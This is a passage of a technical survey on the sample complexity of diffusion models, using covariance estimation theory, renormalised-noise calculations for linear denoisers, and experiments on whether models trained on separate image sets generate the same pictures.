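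$$\mathbb E\|\hat\Sigma-\Sigma\|\ \asymp\ \lambda_1\max\left(\sqrt{\frac{r(\Sigma)}{n}},\ \frac{r(\Sigma)}{n}\right),$$

where $\asymp$ means that each side is at most a constant times the other. The dimension $d$ does not appear. Half of this norm is the maximum-sliced distance that Maillard and Goldt use for centred Gaussians, so the theorem covers that distance too.

The lower bound arises because a finite sample produces a small false correlation between the leading direction and every other direction. The true covariance between the leading direction and direction $k$ is zero, but the sample estimate is typically off by $\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_k/n}$. The squares of these errors add up over $k$ to about $\lambda_1(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)/n$, and the square root of this sum is $\lambda_1\sqrt{r(\Sigma)/n}$. The total error therefore depends on how much variance the other directions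 have, not on how many there are.

The upper bound is harder to prove. An older proof selects up to $9^d$ directions so that every possible direction is close to one of them, then bounds the largest error among those selected. This bound depends on the logarithm of the number of selected directions, which is proportional to $d$, so it contains $d$ even when the data hardly vary along most directions. Later proofs replaced $d$ with the effective rank times a factor of $\log d$. Koltchinskii and Lounici removed the $\log d$ factor with generic chaining, which covers the directions at many scales and measures the distance between two directions by how differently the data vary along them.

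According to *Asymptotically Efficient Estimation of Smooth Functionals of Covariance Operators* (Koltchinskii, 2017), the operator-norm error of the sample covariance, relative to the leading variance, goes to zero if and only if $r(\Sigma)/n$ does. With 1,000 examples, $\sqrt{r/n}$ is about 0.09 for the $1/k$ spectrum and 0.04 for $1/k^2$. These figures omit the theorem's constant. For the flat spectrum, $r/n$ is about 4, so the error is several times the true variance.

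All these errors are relative to the variance of the leading direction. In the $1/k^2$ spectrum, the hundredth direction has a variance of 0.0001, so an error of 0.04 would be 400 times the true value. The theorem does not rule out an error this large in a weak direction, and with fewer than $d$ examples the model always misses some directions completely. For any spectrum, estimating every direction's variance to within 10% of its true value still takes about $420\,d$ examples.

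### Wasserstein distance and KL divergence

For two Gaussians there is a closed formula for the Wasserstein distance $W_2$, which Rippl, Munk and Sturm (2015), in *Limit laws of the empirical Wasserstein distance*, used to study how fast the error of a fitted Gaussian shrinks. With both means at zero,

$$W_2^2=\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma+\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma-2\,\mathrm{tr}\Big[\big(\Sigma^{1/2}\hat\Sigma\,\Sigma^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big].$$

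Let $E=\hat\Sigma-\Sigma$ be the estimation error, written in the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. If we expand the square root for small $E$, the first-order terms cancel. The second-order terms give the first expression below, and the same expansion of the KL divergence gives the second:

$$W_2^2\approx\frac12\sum_{i,j}\frac{E_{ij}^2}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac14\sum_{i,j}\frac{E_{ij}^2}{\lambda_i\lambda_j}.$$

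The average of $E_{ij}^2$ is $\lambda_i\lambda_j/n$ for two different directions and twice that on the diagonal. In the KL divergence this cancels the denominator exactly, so the eigenvalues drop out and the total is $d(d+1)/(4n)$ for every spectrum. In the Wasserstein distance the eigenvalues remain:

$$\mathbb E\,W_2^2\approx\frac1{2n}\left[\sum_{i,j}\frac{\lambda_i\lambda_j}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j}+\frac12\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Sigma\right].$$

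Each term in the sum is at most the smaller of its two eigenvalues, so any pair that includes a weak direction adds very little. The expansion requires $n$ to be well above $d$. For 4,096 coordinates, the expansion gives the following:

| | Flat spectrum | $\lambda_k=1/k$ | $\lambda_k=1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared $W_2$ error as a share of total variance | $1{,}024/n$ | $319/n$ | $4.0/n$ |
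| $W_2$ error relative to typical size, $n=100{,}000$ | 10% | 5.6% | 0.6% |
| Total KL divergence, $n=100{,}000$ | 42.5 nats | 42.5 nats | 42.5 nats |

The $1/k$ spectrum reduces the effective rank by a factor of 460 but the squared Wasserstein error only by a factor of three. The operator norm measures the error along the worst direction, whereas the Wasserstein distance adds up the errors along all directions. The weak directions of this spectrum together hold a good part of the variance. For a power law $\lambda_k\propto k^{-a}$, the number of samples $n$ needed for a given relative Wasserstein error grows in proportion to $d$ if $a$ is below 1, and as $d^{2-a}$ if $a$ is between 1 and 2. It grows as $\log d$ at $a=2$ and stops growing for faster decay, whereas the effective rank stops growing once $a$ exceeds 1.

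Rippl and colleagues proved that, for any fixed dimension, the distribution of $n$ times the squared distance approaches a fixed limit as $n$ grows. The squared distance therefore falls as $1/n$, and the dimension affects only the constants. This is much faster than the rate for the training set itself, whose squared distance from a smooth density falls as $n^{-2/d}$. They also cite Gelbrich's result that the $W_2$ distance between any two distributions is at least the distance between Gaussians with the same means and covariances. A model of photographs with the wrong covariance therefore has at least this much Wasserstein error, however well it captures everything else.

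### Finite data acts like extra noise

The expansion fails when $n$ is below $d$, which is common for images. A different calculation works there. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, applied it to linear denoisers. They showed that a denoiser fitted to $n$ examples, averaged over training sets, multiplies each direction of the noisy input not by the ideal $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$ but by

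$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\kappa},\qquad\text{where}\qquad \kappa=\sigma^2+\frac{\kappa}{n}\,\mathrm{df}(\kappa).$$

The renormalised noise $\kappa$ is always larger than the real noise variance $\sigma^2$, so on average the fitted denoiser behaves like an ideal denoiser for noisier inputs. The equation is self-consistent ($\kappa$ appears on both sides) and has a single positive solution. The result becomes exact as $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion.

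The standard derivation leaves out one example at a time. Write $Q=(\hat\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}$, so that the denoiser is

$$\hat\Sigma Q=\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top Q.$$

Each example $x_i$ appears twice, once in front of $Q$ and once inside it. If $Q_{-i}$ is the same matrix computed without $x_i$, then

$$x_i^\top Q=\frac{x_i^\top Q_{-i}}{1+\delta_i},\qquad \delta_i=\frac{x_i^\top Q_{-i}x_i}{n}.$$

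In high dimension, $\delta_i$ sums over so many directions that it is nearly equal to $\delta=\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma Q)/n$ for every example. Since $x_i$ is independent of $Q_{-i}$, $x_ix_i^\top$ averages to $\Sigma$, so $\hat\Sigma Q\approx\Sigma Q/(1+\delta)$. With the identity $\hat\Sigma Q+\sigma^2Q=I$, this gives $\hat\Sigma Q\approx\Sigma(\Sigma+\kappa I)^{-1}$, where $\kappa=\sigma^2(1+\delta)$. Substituting this result into the definition of $\delta$ gives the equation for $\kappa$.

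As the noise goes to zero, $\kappa$ also goes to zero if there are more examples than coordinates, but otherwise it approaches the value where $\mathrm{df}(\kappa)=n$. In this limit, the degrees of freedom $\mathrm{df}(s)$ are therefore the number of examples needed to bring the renormalised noise down to $s$. For the $1/k^2$ spectrum, 154 examples bring it down to 0.0001.

Take that spectrum with $n=1{,}000$, about a quarter of the 4,096 coordinates. A good approximation to the degrees of freedom is

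$$\mathrm{df}(\kappa)\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt\kappa}\arctan\big(d\sqrt\kappa\big)-\frac12 .$$

Setting this equal to 1,000 gives $\kappa\approx1.95\times10^{-6}$, which is the variance of the 716th direction. The next table repeats the calculation at higher noise levels.

| Noise variance $\sigma^2$ | Renormalised noise $\kappa$ | Direction whose variance equals $\sigma^2$ | Direction whose variance equals $\kappa$ |
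|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0102 | 10th | 10th |
| $10^{-4}$ | $1.17\times10^{-4}$ | 100th | 93rd |
| $10^{-6}$ | $3.83\times10^{-6}$ | 1,000th | 511th |
| 0 | $1.95\times10^{-6}$ | none | 716th |

Limited data have almost no effect at high noise but a large effect at low noise. In directions with variance below $\kappa$, the fitted denoiser on average removes more than half of the input's deviation from the mean, which pulls the output towards the average image. The gap between the fitted and ideal denoisers is largest for variances near $\sigma\sqrt\kappa$. At $\sigma^2=10^{-6}$ this is about the 715th direction, where the ideal denoiser keeps 66% of the input and the fitted one keeps 34% on average.

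The strongest directions are hardly affected, so the overall effect depends on how much of the variance lies in the weak ones. With no noise and 1,000 examples, directions with variance below $\kappa$ hold 0.07% of the total variance for the $1/k^2$ spectrum and about 26% for the $1/k$ spectrum. For the flat spectrum, $\kappa$ is 3.1 times the variance of every direction, so all of the variance lies in directions below $\kappa$.

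The same effect carries over to generated samples. With the deterministic sampler and very noisy starting points, the linear model multiplies standard Gaussian noise by $\hat\Sigma^{1/2}$. The sample covariance is correct on average, but its square root is not. Koltchinskii showed more generally that the bias in a smooth function of the covariance is typically of order $r(\Sigma)/n$, which can exceed the random error when the effective rank is above $\sqrt n$. Wang and colleagues found the average of the square root by integrating the denoiser's shrinkage over all noise levels:

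$$\mathbb E\big[\hat\Sigma^{1/2}\big]\approx\frac2\pi\int_0^\infty\Sigma\,\big(\Sigma+\kappa(u^2)I\big)^{-1}du .$$

With infinite data, $\kappa(u^2)=u^2$ and the integral is exactly $\Sigma^{1/2}$. In the example with 1,000 training points, the integral is about half the correct value for the 1,000th direction.

Wang and colleagues interpret this as a loss of variance in the generated samples. In the linear model that cannot be quite right, because the samples have covariance $\hat\Sigma$, whose average is $\Sigma$. The variance along any fixed direction is therefore correct on average, but its source changes. Along the 1,000th direction, only about a quarter of the variance comes from the starting noise in that direction in a way that is the same for every training set. The rest depends on the training set, and much of it comes from other components of the noise. If we average the images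 that many models produce from the same starting noise, these contributions largely cancel, and the average image lacks detail.

### Where two denoisers disagree

The shrinkage describes the average denoiser, which determines the bias. Wang and colleagues also calculated the variance between training sets. Let $y_j$ be the noisy input's deviation from the mean along direction $j$. The variance of the denoiser's output along direction $k$ is then approximately

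$$\frac{\kappa^2}{n-\mathrm{df}_2(\kappa)}\cdot\frac{\lambda_k}{(\lambda_k+\kappa)^2}\cdot\sum_j\frac{\lambda_j\,y_j^2}{(\lambda_j+\kappa)^2},\qquad \mathrm{df}_2(\kappa)=\sum_j\left(\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda_j+\kappa}\right)^2 .$$

The expected squared difference between two independently trained models is twice the variance. The formula holds for typical inputs, but an additional term can matter if an input deviates from the mean almost exactly along direction $k$.

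The two denoisers disagree most where the middle factor peaks, at $\lambda_k=\kappa$. A denoiser keeps nearly all of a very strong direction and almost none of a very weak one, so a moderate relative error in the estimated variance has little effect on either. When the variance is close to $\kappa$, the denoiser keeps about half, and the same error changes the output most. In the example with 1,000 training points, the disagreement is greatest near the 10th direction when $\sigma^2=0.01$ and near the 511th when $\sigma^2=10^{-6}$.

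Wang and colleagues checked this with linear denoisers fitted to two separate sets of 1,000 colour face photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels. The outputs differed in the broad outline of the face at high noise and in fine highlights at low noise. The squared difference along each direction matched the formula, including the factor of two. The last factor in the formula implies that disagreement is greater for inputs far from the mean along strong directions. At $\sigma^2=1$, the predicted and measured disagreements for individual noisy images had a correlation of 0.94.

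Summing the variance over directions and averaging over inputs also shows why fast decay does not reduce the KL divergence. When $n$ is large, the total is approximately

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{df}(\sigma^2)\,\big[\mathrm{df}(\sigma^2)-\mathrm{df}_2(\sigma^2)\big].$$

For the $1/k^2$ spectrum, this error is about $1.2/n$ at every noise level well between the largest and smallest standard deviations in the data. At lower noise the denoiser has to estimate more directions, but each has less variance, and the two effects cancel. But the KL divergence weights the error by $\sigma^{-3}$, so nearly all of it comes from noise about as small as the variation in the weakest directions. Noise levels between $\sigma=0.1$ and $\sigma=1$ contribute about $60/n$ nats, out of a total of about $4.2\times10^6/n$.

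### Overfitting with fewer examples than coordinates

The KL divergence does depend on the spectrum when $n$ is below $d$ and the model has a small constant $c$ added to its eigenvalues. Merger and Goldt derived a formula for its average over training sets. The formula contains a quantity $q$ that solves a self-consistent equation, and $c+dq/n$ is the same renormalised noise $\kappa$, with $c$ in place of $\sigma^2$. In terms of $\kappa$, and without the small contribution from estimating the mean, the divergence from model to truth is

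$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\approx\frac12\left[\mathrm{df}(\kappa)-n\log\frac{\kappa}{c}+\sum_k\log\frac{\lambda_k\,\kappa}{c\,(\lambda_k+\kappa)}+c\sum_k\frac1{\lambda_k}\right].$$

The terms with logarithms include the divergence due to the missing directions, which is smaller when the eigenvalues decay fast. The last term is the divergence due to using a constant that is too large for the weakest directions. The table gives the divergence per coordinate for $n=1{,}000$ and $d=4{,}096$, with the eigenvalues scaled to average one.

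| Constant $c$ | Flat spectrum | $\lambda_k\propto1/k^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 3.3 | 0.70 |
| 0.0003 | 2.9 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | about 900 |

With $c=0.0001$, fast decay reduces the divergence almost fivefold, but it is still about 2,850 nats. The best constant is close to 0.8 for the flat spectrum and 0.0003 for the fast-decaying one, in line with Merger and Goldt's finding that faster decay calls for weaker regularisation. If each spectrum gets its best constant, the flat one has the lower divergence, because adding the same variance in every direction suits flat data but not data with a steep spectrum. The benefit of fast decay for the KL divergence therefore depends on using a small constant chosen in advance.

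Merger and Goldt found a similar pattern in the gap between training and test loss. Their denoisers predict the noise in an input, and the gap is largest at low noise in directions where the training set has no variance. A denoiser fitted to such data treats everything along those directions as noise. If the noise variance is 0.01 and new images have a variance of 0.1 in one of those directions, this adds about 10 to the average squared error, even though the noise to be predicted is scaled to variance one. A penalty on large weights reduces this error considerably.

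Stopping training early also helps. Under gradient descent, a linear denoiser learns each direction at a rate proportional to the variance of the noised training data along it. It therefore learns most slowly in directions where the clean training data don't vary, and at low noise these directions cause the most overfitting. In simulations with 1,000 coordinates, the best stopping time was later when the spectrum decayed faster or the training set was larger. With a steep spectrum, the test loss also rose more gradually after its minimum, so the exact stopping time mattered less.

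The training target affects how clearly the loss shows the problem. The optimal linear denoiser generates the same distribution whether it predicts the clean image or the noise, but the clean-image loss gives much less weight to the missing directions. Merger and Goldt found that for a steep spectrum, the clean-image loss was nearly the same for three training set sizes, while the noise-prediction loss and the KL divergence differed clearly. A model can therefore have a low error on clean images and still have a large KL divergence.

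In the paper's experiments, the losses of linear denoisers trained on real images followed the theory, while U-nets reached a lower test loss when data were plentiful. The formula also closely matched the KL divergence below $n=d$ in simulations of Gaussians with the covariances of CelebA, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The simulations confirm the calculation for realistic spectra, but they do not test the assumption that the data are Gaussian.

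The change in behaviour stayed near $n=d$ for every spectrum that Merger and Goldt tried. This may be because the model resolves at most about one direction per example, even when the spectrum decays quickly. For a power law with $a>1$ and $n$ well below $d$, the number of directions with variance above the renormalised noise $\kappa$ is about $n\,\sin(\pi/a)\,a/\pi$, which is $0.64\,n$ for $a=2$ and $0.90\,n$ for $a=4$. Faster decay does make the missing directions less important.

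### Fine detail comes last

The weak directions of image data, which carry the fine detail, need the most examples. For the $1/k^2$ spectrum, it takes 15 examples for the renormalised noise at $\sigma=0$ to fall to the variance of the 10th direction, 154 for the 100th, and about 2,230 for the 2,000th. Wang and colleagues saw the same order in samples from two linear models trained on separate datasets. As the datasets grew, the difference between the two models' samples began to shrink immediately in the leading directions, but in the weak directions it stayed the same until the datasets were much larger.

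Weak directions also take longer to train. *First Learn, Then Memorize* (Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2026) studies networks so wide that their weights barely move during training, which allows the learning dynamics to be solved. As in the linear model, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to its variance after noise is added. With a noise variance of 0.0001, the 100th direction of the $1/k^2$ spectrum takes about 5,000 times as long to learn as the first.

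Memorisation comes later still in their theory, because the time it takes grows in proportion to $n/d$. But it may start before the network has learned the finest details. With the average variance scaled to one, the ratio of memorisation time to learning time for a direction is of the order of $n/d$ times the direction's noised variance. If the formula still holds for very weak directions, a network trained on 24 examples per coordinate would start to memorise at about the time it learned directions with a noised variance near $1/24$, and before it learned the weaker ones.

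## Do models trained on separate data agree?

For a Gaussian, we can calculate how far a model is from the true distribution. We cannot do this for photographs because nobody knows their distribution, but we can train two models on separate sets of photographs and compare what they generate. This comparison measures the variance of the learned model, but not its bias.

### The experiment on faces

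Kadkhodaie and colleagues shrank CelebA portraits to 80 by 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates, and split the rest into two sets with no images in common. They trained U-Nets with 7.6 million parameters on subsets of each set, ranging from 1 to 100,000 images. For each subset size, they gave the two models the same noise and measured the cosine similarity of the resulting images, which is near 1 for images that differ only in contrast and near 0 for unrelated ones.

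With up to 100 training images, each network reproduced pictures from its own set, so the two outputs were unrelated. With 1,000, the outputs still resembled a training image but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks generated nearly the same face, which was in neither training set. A network trained on one image had a high denoising error on all others. With 100,000 training images, the error was the same on training images and new images at every noise level.

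Even then, the two models sometimes produced different faces from the same starting noise, with their paths separating about halfway through generation. The transition was similar for photographs of bedrooms, except that networks trained on 100 images combined patches from several of them. A smaller convolutional network trained on 20,000 bedroom images of 32 by 32 pixels also agreed with its counterpart. Maillard and Goldt repeated the face experiment with a standard U-Net and a standard sampler, four times at each training set size, and found the same transition.

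Kadkhodaie and colleagues measured the gap between training and test error for images from 20 to 160 pixels wide, using larger networks for larger images. Closing the gap took more training images at higher resolution, but the increase was much smaller from 80 to 160 pixels than from 40 to 80, although the number of pixels quadruples each time. They suggest that once the coarse content of an image is fixed, its fine details depend mainly on their surroundings and so take less data to learn. This fits the theory of distributions built from small parts. However, the gap measures overfitting, and it can close while the model is still far from the true distribution.

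### Which noise the models share

In the original experiment, both models received the same starting noise and the same fresh noise, which the sampler adds at every step. In *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026) reran the published face models to separate the effects of the two kinds of noise. The average similarity was 0.91 when the fresh noise was shared and 0.02 when it was not. When the fresh noise was shared, using different starting noise only lowered the similarity from 0.93 to 0.89.

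The sampler's settings explain why the starting noise matters so little. In the original experiment, each step removes 1% of the estimated noise and adds enough new noise that the total level falls by only 0.1%. If the estimates are correct, after 500 steps the total noise level is 61% of its initial value, but the starting noise has shrunk to 0.7% of its original size. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Consistency in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used a deterministic sampler, where the starting noise is the only source of randomness, and found that models with different architectures and training procedures often generate very similar pictures from the same noise.

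Emmerling and colleagues also trained two models on 500 butterfly pictures each, and these agreed closely when they shared the fresh noise. This seems to contradict the finding that small training sets lead to copying, but the models made only 50 passes through their data, against 1,000 in the original experiment, and may have had too little time to memorise it. The number of images needed, such as 100,000, therefore depends on more than the images themselves.

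Agreement also depends on the noise level. In *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, Pavlova and Wei (2025) trained two U-Nets on separate sets of 100,000 faces each and gave both the same lightly noised photographs. At $\sigma=1$, the two networks moved the picture in nearly the same direction. At $\sigma=0.001$, the cosine similarity between their directions was only about 0.55. The original sampler stops at $\sigma=0.05$, so its pictures could not show this disagreement.

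However, an excess error at $\sigma=0.001$ counts 125,000 times as much in the bound on the KL divergence as the same excess at 0.05. Kadkhodaie and colleagues conclude from the matching pictures that the two networks have learned nearly the same density. The pictures support this for the visible features of faces, but not for the finest variations in pixel values. Part of the disagreement may come from training, which gives little weight to very low noise, so more images might not remove that part.

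### A preference for harmonic patterns

An unrestricted denoiser would need far more than 100,000 faces, so something in the network must limit what it can learn. To find out what, Kadkhodaie and colleagues examined how the output changes when the input changes slightly. Their networks have no additive constants, and the matrix of these changes is nearly symmetric, so the output is approximately

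$$f(y)=\sum_k \eta_k(y)\,\big(y\cdot e_k(y)\big)\,e_k(y).$$

The $e_k$ are perpendicular directions in the space of images, and $\eta_k$ is the fraction of the input that the network keeps along each. A linear denoiser has the same form but uses the same covariance eigenvectors for every image, whereas the U-Net's directions depend on the noisy input. For a face, these directions look like waves that run along the contours and across the smooth regions, and the waves are finer for smaller $\eta_k$. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call them geometry-adaptive harmonic bases. A few of these waves are enough to represent most of a face, so the network can keep those and discard most of the noise.

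They tested the idea on synthetic images for which theory describes the best denoiser. In one set, smooth regions meet at smooth contours, and $\alpha$ measures the smoothness of both. The lowest possible squared error falls as $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ as the noise level $\sigma$ decreases, and denoising with wave-like patterns adapted to the contours achieves this rate. U-Nets trained on 100,000 such images came close to the predicted exponent for several values of $\alpha$. The predictions cover only the exponent, so the networks' error could still exceed the minimum by a constant factor.

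Pictures of a single disk are a harder case for the network. Five numbers determine each picture: two for the disk's position, one for its size and two for the brightness of disk and background. At low noise the ideal denoiser keeps five directions and has a squared error of about $5\sigma^2$. The trained network kept those five but also kept wave patterns along the disk's edge and in the background, and it kept more of them as the noise fell. Even with 100,000 training pictures, its error decreased more slowly than the ideal denoiser's. Two networks trained on separate sets of disk pictures would probably share this flaw, so comparing them would not reveal it.

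A network's denoising performance depends heavily on how well its architecture suits the data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues showed this by rearranging the pixels of every portrait in the same random order. An ideal denoiser would do equally well on the shuffled images, since it could restore the order, remove the noise and shuffle again. A linear denoiser would also be unaffected, because rearranging the coordinates leaves the covariance spectrum unchanged. The convolutional network did much worse, because it is biased toward smooth local patterns, which shuffling destroys.

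### How much a linear model predicts

Wang and colleagues looked for a simpler explanation for the agreement. They trained U-Nets and diffusion transformers on two separate sets of 30,000 faces from FFHQ, a collection of portraits from the photo site Flickr. Given the same starting noise and a deterministic sampler, the four networks produced similar faces, which were closer to one another than to the nearest training image. A linear model that used only the mean and covariance of the training images also produced a similar face, though a blurrier one at higher resolution. Its outputs for the two sets were almost identical.

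The linear model works because generation fixes the broad layout of a picture while the noise is still high. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Gaussian Score Approximation for Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that, at moderate to high noise, a trained network's score is close to that of a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the training data. Two large random samples of faces have nearly the same mean and leading directions of variation, so networks trained on them begin generation in nearly the same way.

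Wang and colleagues extended the comparison to animal faces, bedrooms, churches and the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 300 to 30,000 images per set. With up to about 1,000 images, the networks mostly copied their training data. With 3,000 or more, the images they generated were no closer to their own training set than to the other one, and these images moved closer to the linear prediction as the sets grew. At every set size, transformers trained on separate data agreed with each other more closely than U-Nets did.

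The linear model is a much weaker predictor for individual pictures. Pictures closer to the linear prediction agreed better across the two sets, but the correlation was only 0.244, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in agreement. The theory of renormalised noise uses only the covariance and the number of images to predict which starting noise should cause the most disagreement. For U-Nets trained on 30,000 faces, the rank correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.33 over 1,000 starting points, compared with a correlation of 0.94 for single denoising steps of linear models. The correlation disappeared in networks that copied their training images.

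To test whether shared statistics matter, Wang and colleagues trained models on sets of faces with different statistics. They ranked faces by their second principal component and took 3,000 from the bottom, middle or top of the ranking. Another set combined the two extremes, which gave it more variance along that component than a random set would have. Models trained on these sets agreed much less than models trained on random sets, for both architectures, and U-Nets trained on 10,000 images per set showed the same effect. Agreement therefore depends on the training distributions being similar. The experiment does not show that the mean and covariance alone are responsible, because faces sorted this way probably differ in many other respects, such as pose or lighting.

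Deep networks also depart from the linear theory in several ways:

- They disagree far more than it predicts. As the training sets grew, disagreement fell mainly in the strongest directions, and in the middle and weak ones it stayed the same or even rose.
- Networks trained on 3,000 faces generated smooth, average-looking portraits with too little variance in the middle and weak directions. A linear model's samples have the right variance on average, so shrinkage of the linear kind cannot fully explain this.
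- When training continued for 250,000 steps instead of 50,000, the pictures first approached the linear prediction and then drifted away from it. Agreement between the two models declined at the same time.

The last result suggests that much of the agreement comes from what the networks learn early in training. They become less alike as they later learn features that a Gaussian cannot represent, or details of their own training sets.

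### An exact calculation

For linear models, Maillard and Goldt calculated both copying and agreement exactly. Let $\tilde x(z)$ be the picture that a model generates from noise $z$. The memorisation overlap $m$ is its cosine similarity to the most similar training example, and the agreement overlap $q$ compares two models trained on separate data:

$$m=\mathbb E_z\max_i\frac{|x_i\cdot\tilde x(z)|}{\|x_i\|\,\|\tilde x(z)\|},\qquad q=\mathbb E_z\frac{|\tilde x_1(z)\cdot\tilde x_2(z)|}{\|\tilde x_1(z)\|\,\|\tilde x_2(z)\|}.$$

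They assume Gaussian data with equal variance in all directions, except for at most a few directions with larger variance. When $n$ is much smaller than $d$, the training examples are nearly perpendicular and nearly equal in length, and each sample is a weighted sum of them with random Gaussian weights. With one example, $m=1$ because the sample is a multiple of that example. With two, $m$ is about 0.90. For larger $n$ it is approximately $\sqrt{2\log n/n}$, which is 0.30 for 100 examples and 0.12 for 1,000. This value does not depend on $d$, so on this measure memorisation fades after a few hundred examples even if each has a million coordinates.

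A model with a low $m$ can still depend on its training set, because every sample is an exact combination of training examples as long as $n$ is below $d$. Linear models also never copy the way deep networks do. They blend all their training examples, whereas a U-Net trained on 100 faces reproduces one of them.

Agreement takes much more data. With only a few examples per model, two samples are as unrelated as two random vectors, and $q$ is about $0.8/\sqrt d$. It becomes substantial when $n$ is comparable to $d$. To calculate it, recall that the model multiplies $z$ by the square root of its sample covariance. The eigenvectors of two independent sample covariances point in unrelated directions, so on average each eigenvector of one has a squared overlap of $1/d$ with each eigenvector of the other. The average inner product of the two samples then splits into a product of two equal factors,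 and without regularisation

$$q=\left(\mathbb E\sqrt s\right)^2,$$

where $s$ is a random eigenvalue from the Marchenko–Pastur law. At $n=d$ the average of $\sqrt s$ is $8/(3\pi)\approx0.849$, which gives $q\approx0.72$. At $n=10d$, $q$ is about 0.975. It rises smoothly, with no sudden transition. A single strong hidden factor changes only one of the $d$ eigenvalues, so $q$ hardly depends on whether the models have found it.

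The same eigenvalues determine the KL divergence. Because $s$ averages to one, $1-q$ is exactly the variance of $\sqrt s$. The divergence per coordinate from model to truth is the average of $-\log\sqrt s$. If the eigenvalues are all close to one, both quantities are small, and if they are spread out, both are large. Maillard and Goldt turned this into bounds on both sides. Without regularisation, and for $n>d$, they are

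$$-\tfrac12\log q\ \le\ \tfrac1d D_{\mathrm{KL}}\ \le\ 2\,\big(1-\log\lambda_-\big)(1-q),$$

where $\lambda_-$ is the lower edge of the eigenvalues. The lower bound holds because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For the upper bound, they replace $-\log$ with a parabola that lies above it over the whole range of eigenvalues. The average of the parabola depends only on the mean and variance of $\sqrt s$, and $q$ determines both.

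| Load $n/d$ | Agreement $q$ | Lower bound | KL per coordinate, model to truth | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.097 | – | infinite | – |
| 0.5 | 0.435 | – | infinite | – |
| 1 | 0.720 | 0.164 | 0.500 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.870 | 0.070 | 0.153 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.026 | 0.089 |
| 100 | 0.9975 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0061 |

For large $n$, both $1-q$ and the divergence per coordinate are about $d/(4n)$, so the total divergence is about $d\,(1-q)$. In high dimension, models can therefore agree closely and still have a large total error. With 4,096 coordinates and 100,000 examples, $q$ is 0.99, but the total variation distance from the truth is almost 1. For the total divergence to be as low as 0.02 nats, $q$ would have to be about 0.999995.

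These bounds depend on the flat spectrum. When $n$ exceeds $d$, the KL divergence is the same for a decaying spectrum as for a flat one, but two models agree much more easily because a few high-variance directions make up most of each sample. With 1,000 examples of 4,096 coordinates, half the squared difference between the two models' samples is 77% of the total variance for a flat spectrum, but only about 0.5% if the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $1/k^2$. Without regularisation, both models still have infinite KL divergence from the truth.

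In the face experiment, the load rises from 0.16 at 1,000 portraits to 16 at 100,000. Over this range, $q$ for flat data rises from 0.15 to 0.98, but its resemblance to the agreement between the face networks is probably a coincidence. Faces have a steep spectrum, so linear models would agree well at 1,000 images. Deep networks trained on that many faces disagree because each still copies its own training set.

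### Agreeing on the wrong distribution

A linear model can also converge to the wrong distribution. Suppose the coordinates are independent and uniformly distributed with variance one. Two linear models trained on separate samples of such data come to agree just as they would on Gaussian data, but both approach a Gaussian whose divergence from the true distribution is 0.176 nats per coordinate. With 4,096 coordinates, the total divergence never falls below about 720 nats.

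*Information-Geometric Decomposition of Generalization Error in Unsupervised Learning* (2026) divides the expected KL divergence from truth to model into three parts. The model error is the divergence from the truth to the closest distribution the model can represent. The data bias is the gap between that distribution and a geometric average of the trained models. The variance is the mean divergence from that average to the individual models. For the uniform data at $n=10d$, the three are 0.176, 0.003 and 0.027 nats per coordinate. The agreement test depends only on the variance, which falls to 0.0025 at $n=100d$. The data bias has almost vanished by then too, but the model error is still 0.176.

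With Gaussian data, the model error is zero, and most of the remaining divergence is variance when $n$ is well above $d$. This is why $q$ can bound the KL divergence in Maillard and Goldt's calculation. It can fail to do so for other distributions, as in their example of two models that miss the same clusters.

Suppose the true distribution has ten equally likely, well-separated clusters, and both models reproduce the same nine exactly but miss the tenth. Their similarity is 1, and every sample looks genuine. Each model's total variation distance from the truth is 0.1, and the KL divergence from truth to model is infinite. The KL divergence from model to truth is $\log(10/9)\approx0.105$ nats, because it is computed only where the model puts probability.

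Two separate random samples of 100,000 examples will almost certainly both include examples from a cluster of probability 0.1. If the models trained on them both missed that cluster, the cause would have to be something the models share, such as their architecture or training procedure. The two training sets also usually come from the same collection. Two halves of CelebA both consist of celebrity portraits, so even perfect agreement would not show that the models had learned the distribution of faces in general.

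### Why the test suits diffusion models

The test requires that two models of the same distribution give the same output from the same noise. Diffusion models with a deterministic sampler meet this requirement, because a distribution has only one score at each noise level, and these scores together determine the output for each noise input. If two such models give different outputs from the same noise, at least one has the wrong score.

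GANs and variational autoencoders also turn a short vector of Gaussian noise into a picture, but the distribution of pictures does not determine which picture each vector produces. Gaussian noise has the same distribution after any rotation, so rotating the vector before it enters the generator changes the picture it produces without changing the distribution of pictures. Two GANs that had both learned the distribution perfectly could produce different pictures from every vector. Disagreement between GANs therefore does not show that they failed to capture the distribution, although an earlier version of *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took it as a sign that they had. Wang and colleagues suggest aligning the noise spaces of two GANs before comparing them. They cite evidence that, after a suitable choice of axes, the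 main directions in different face GANs control similar features, such as the orientation of the head.

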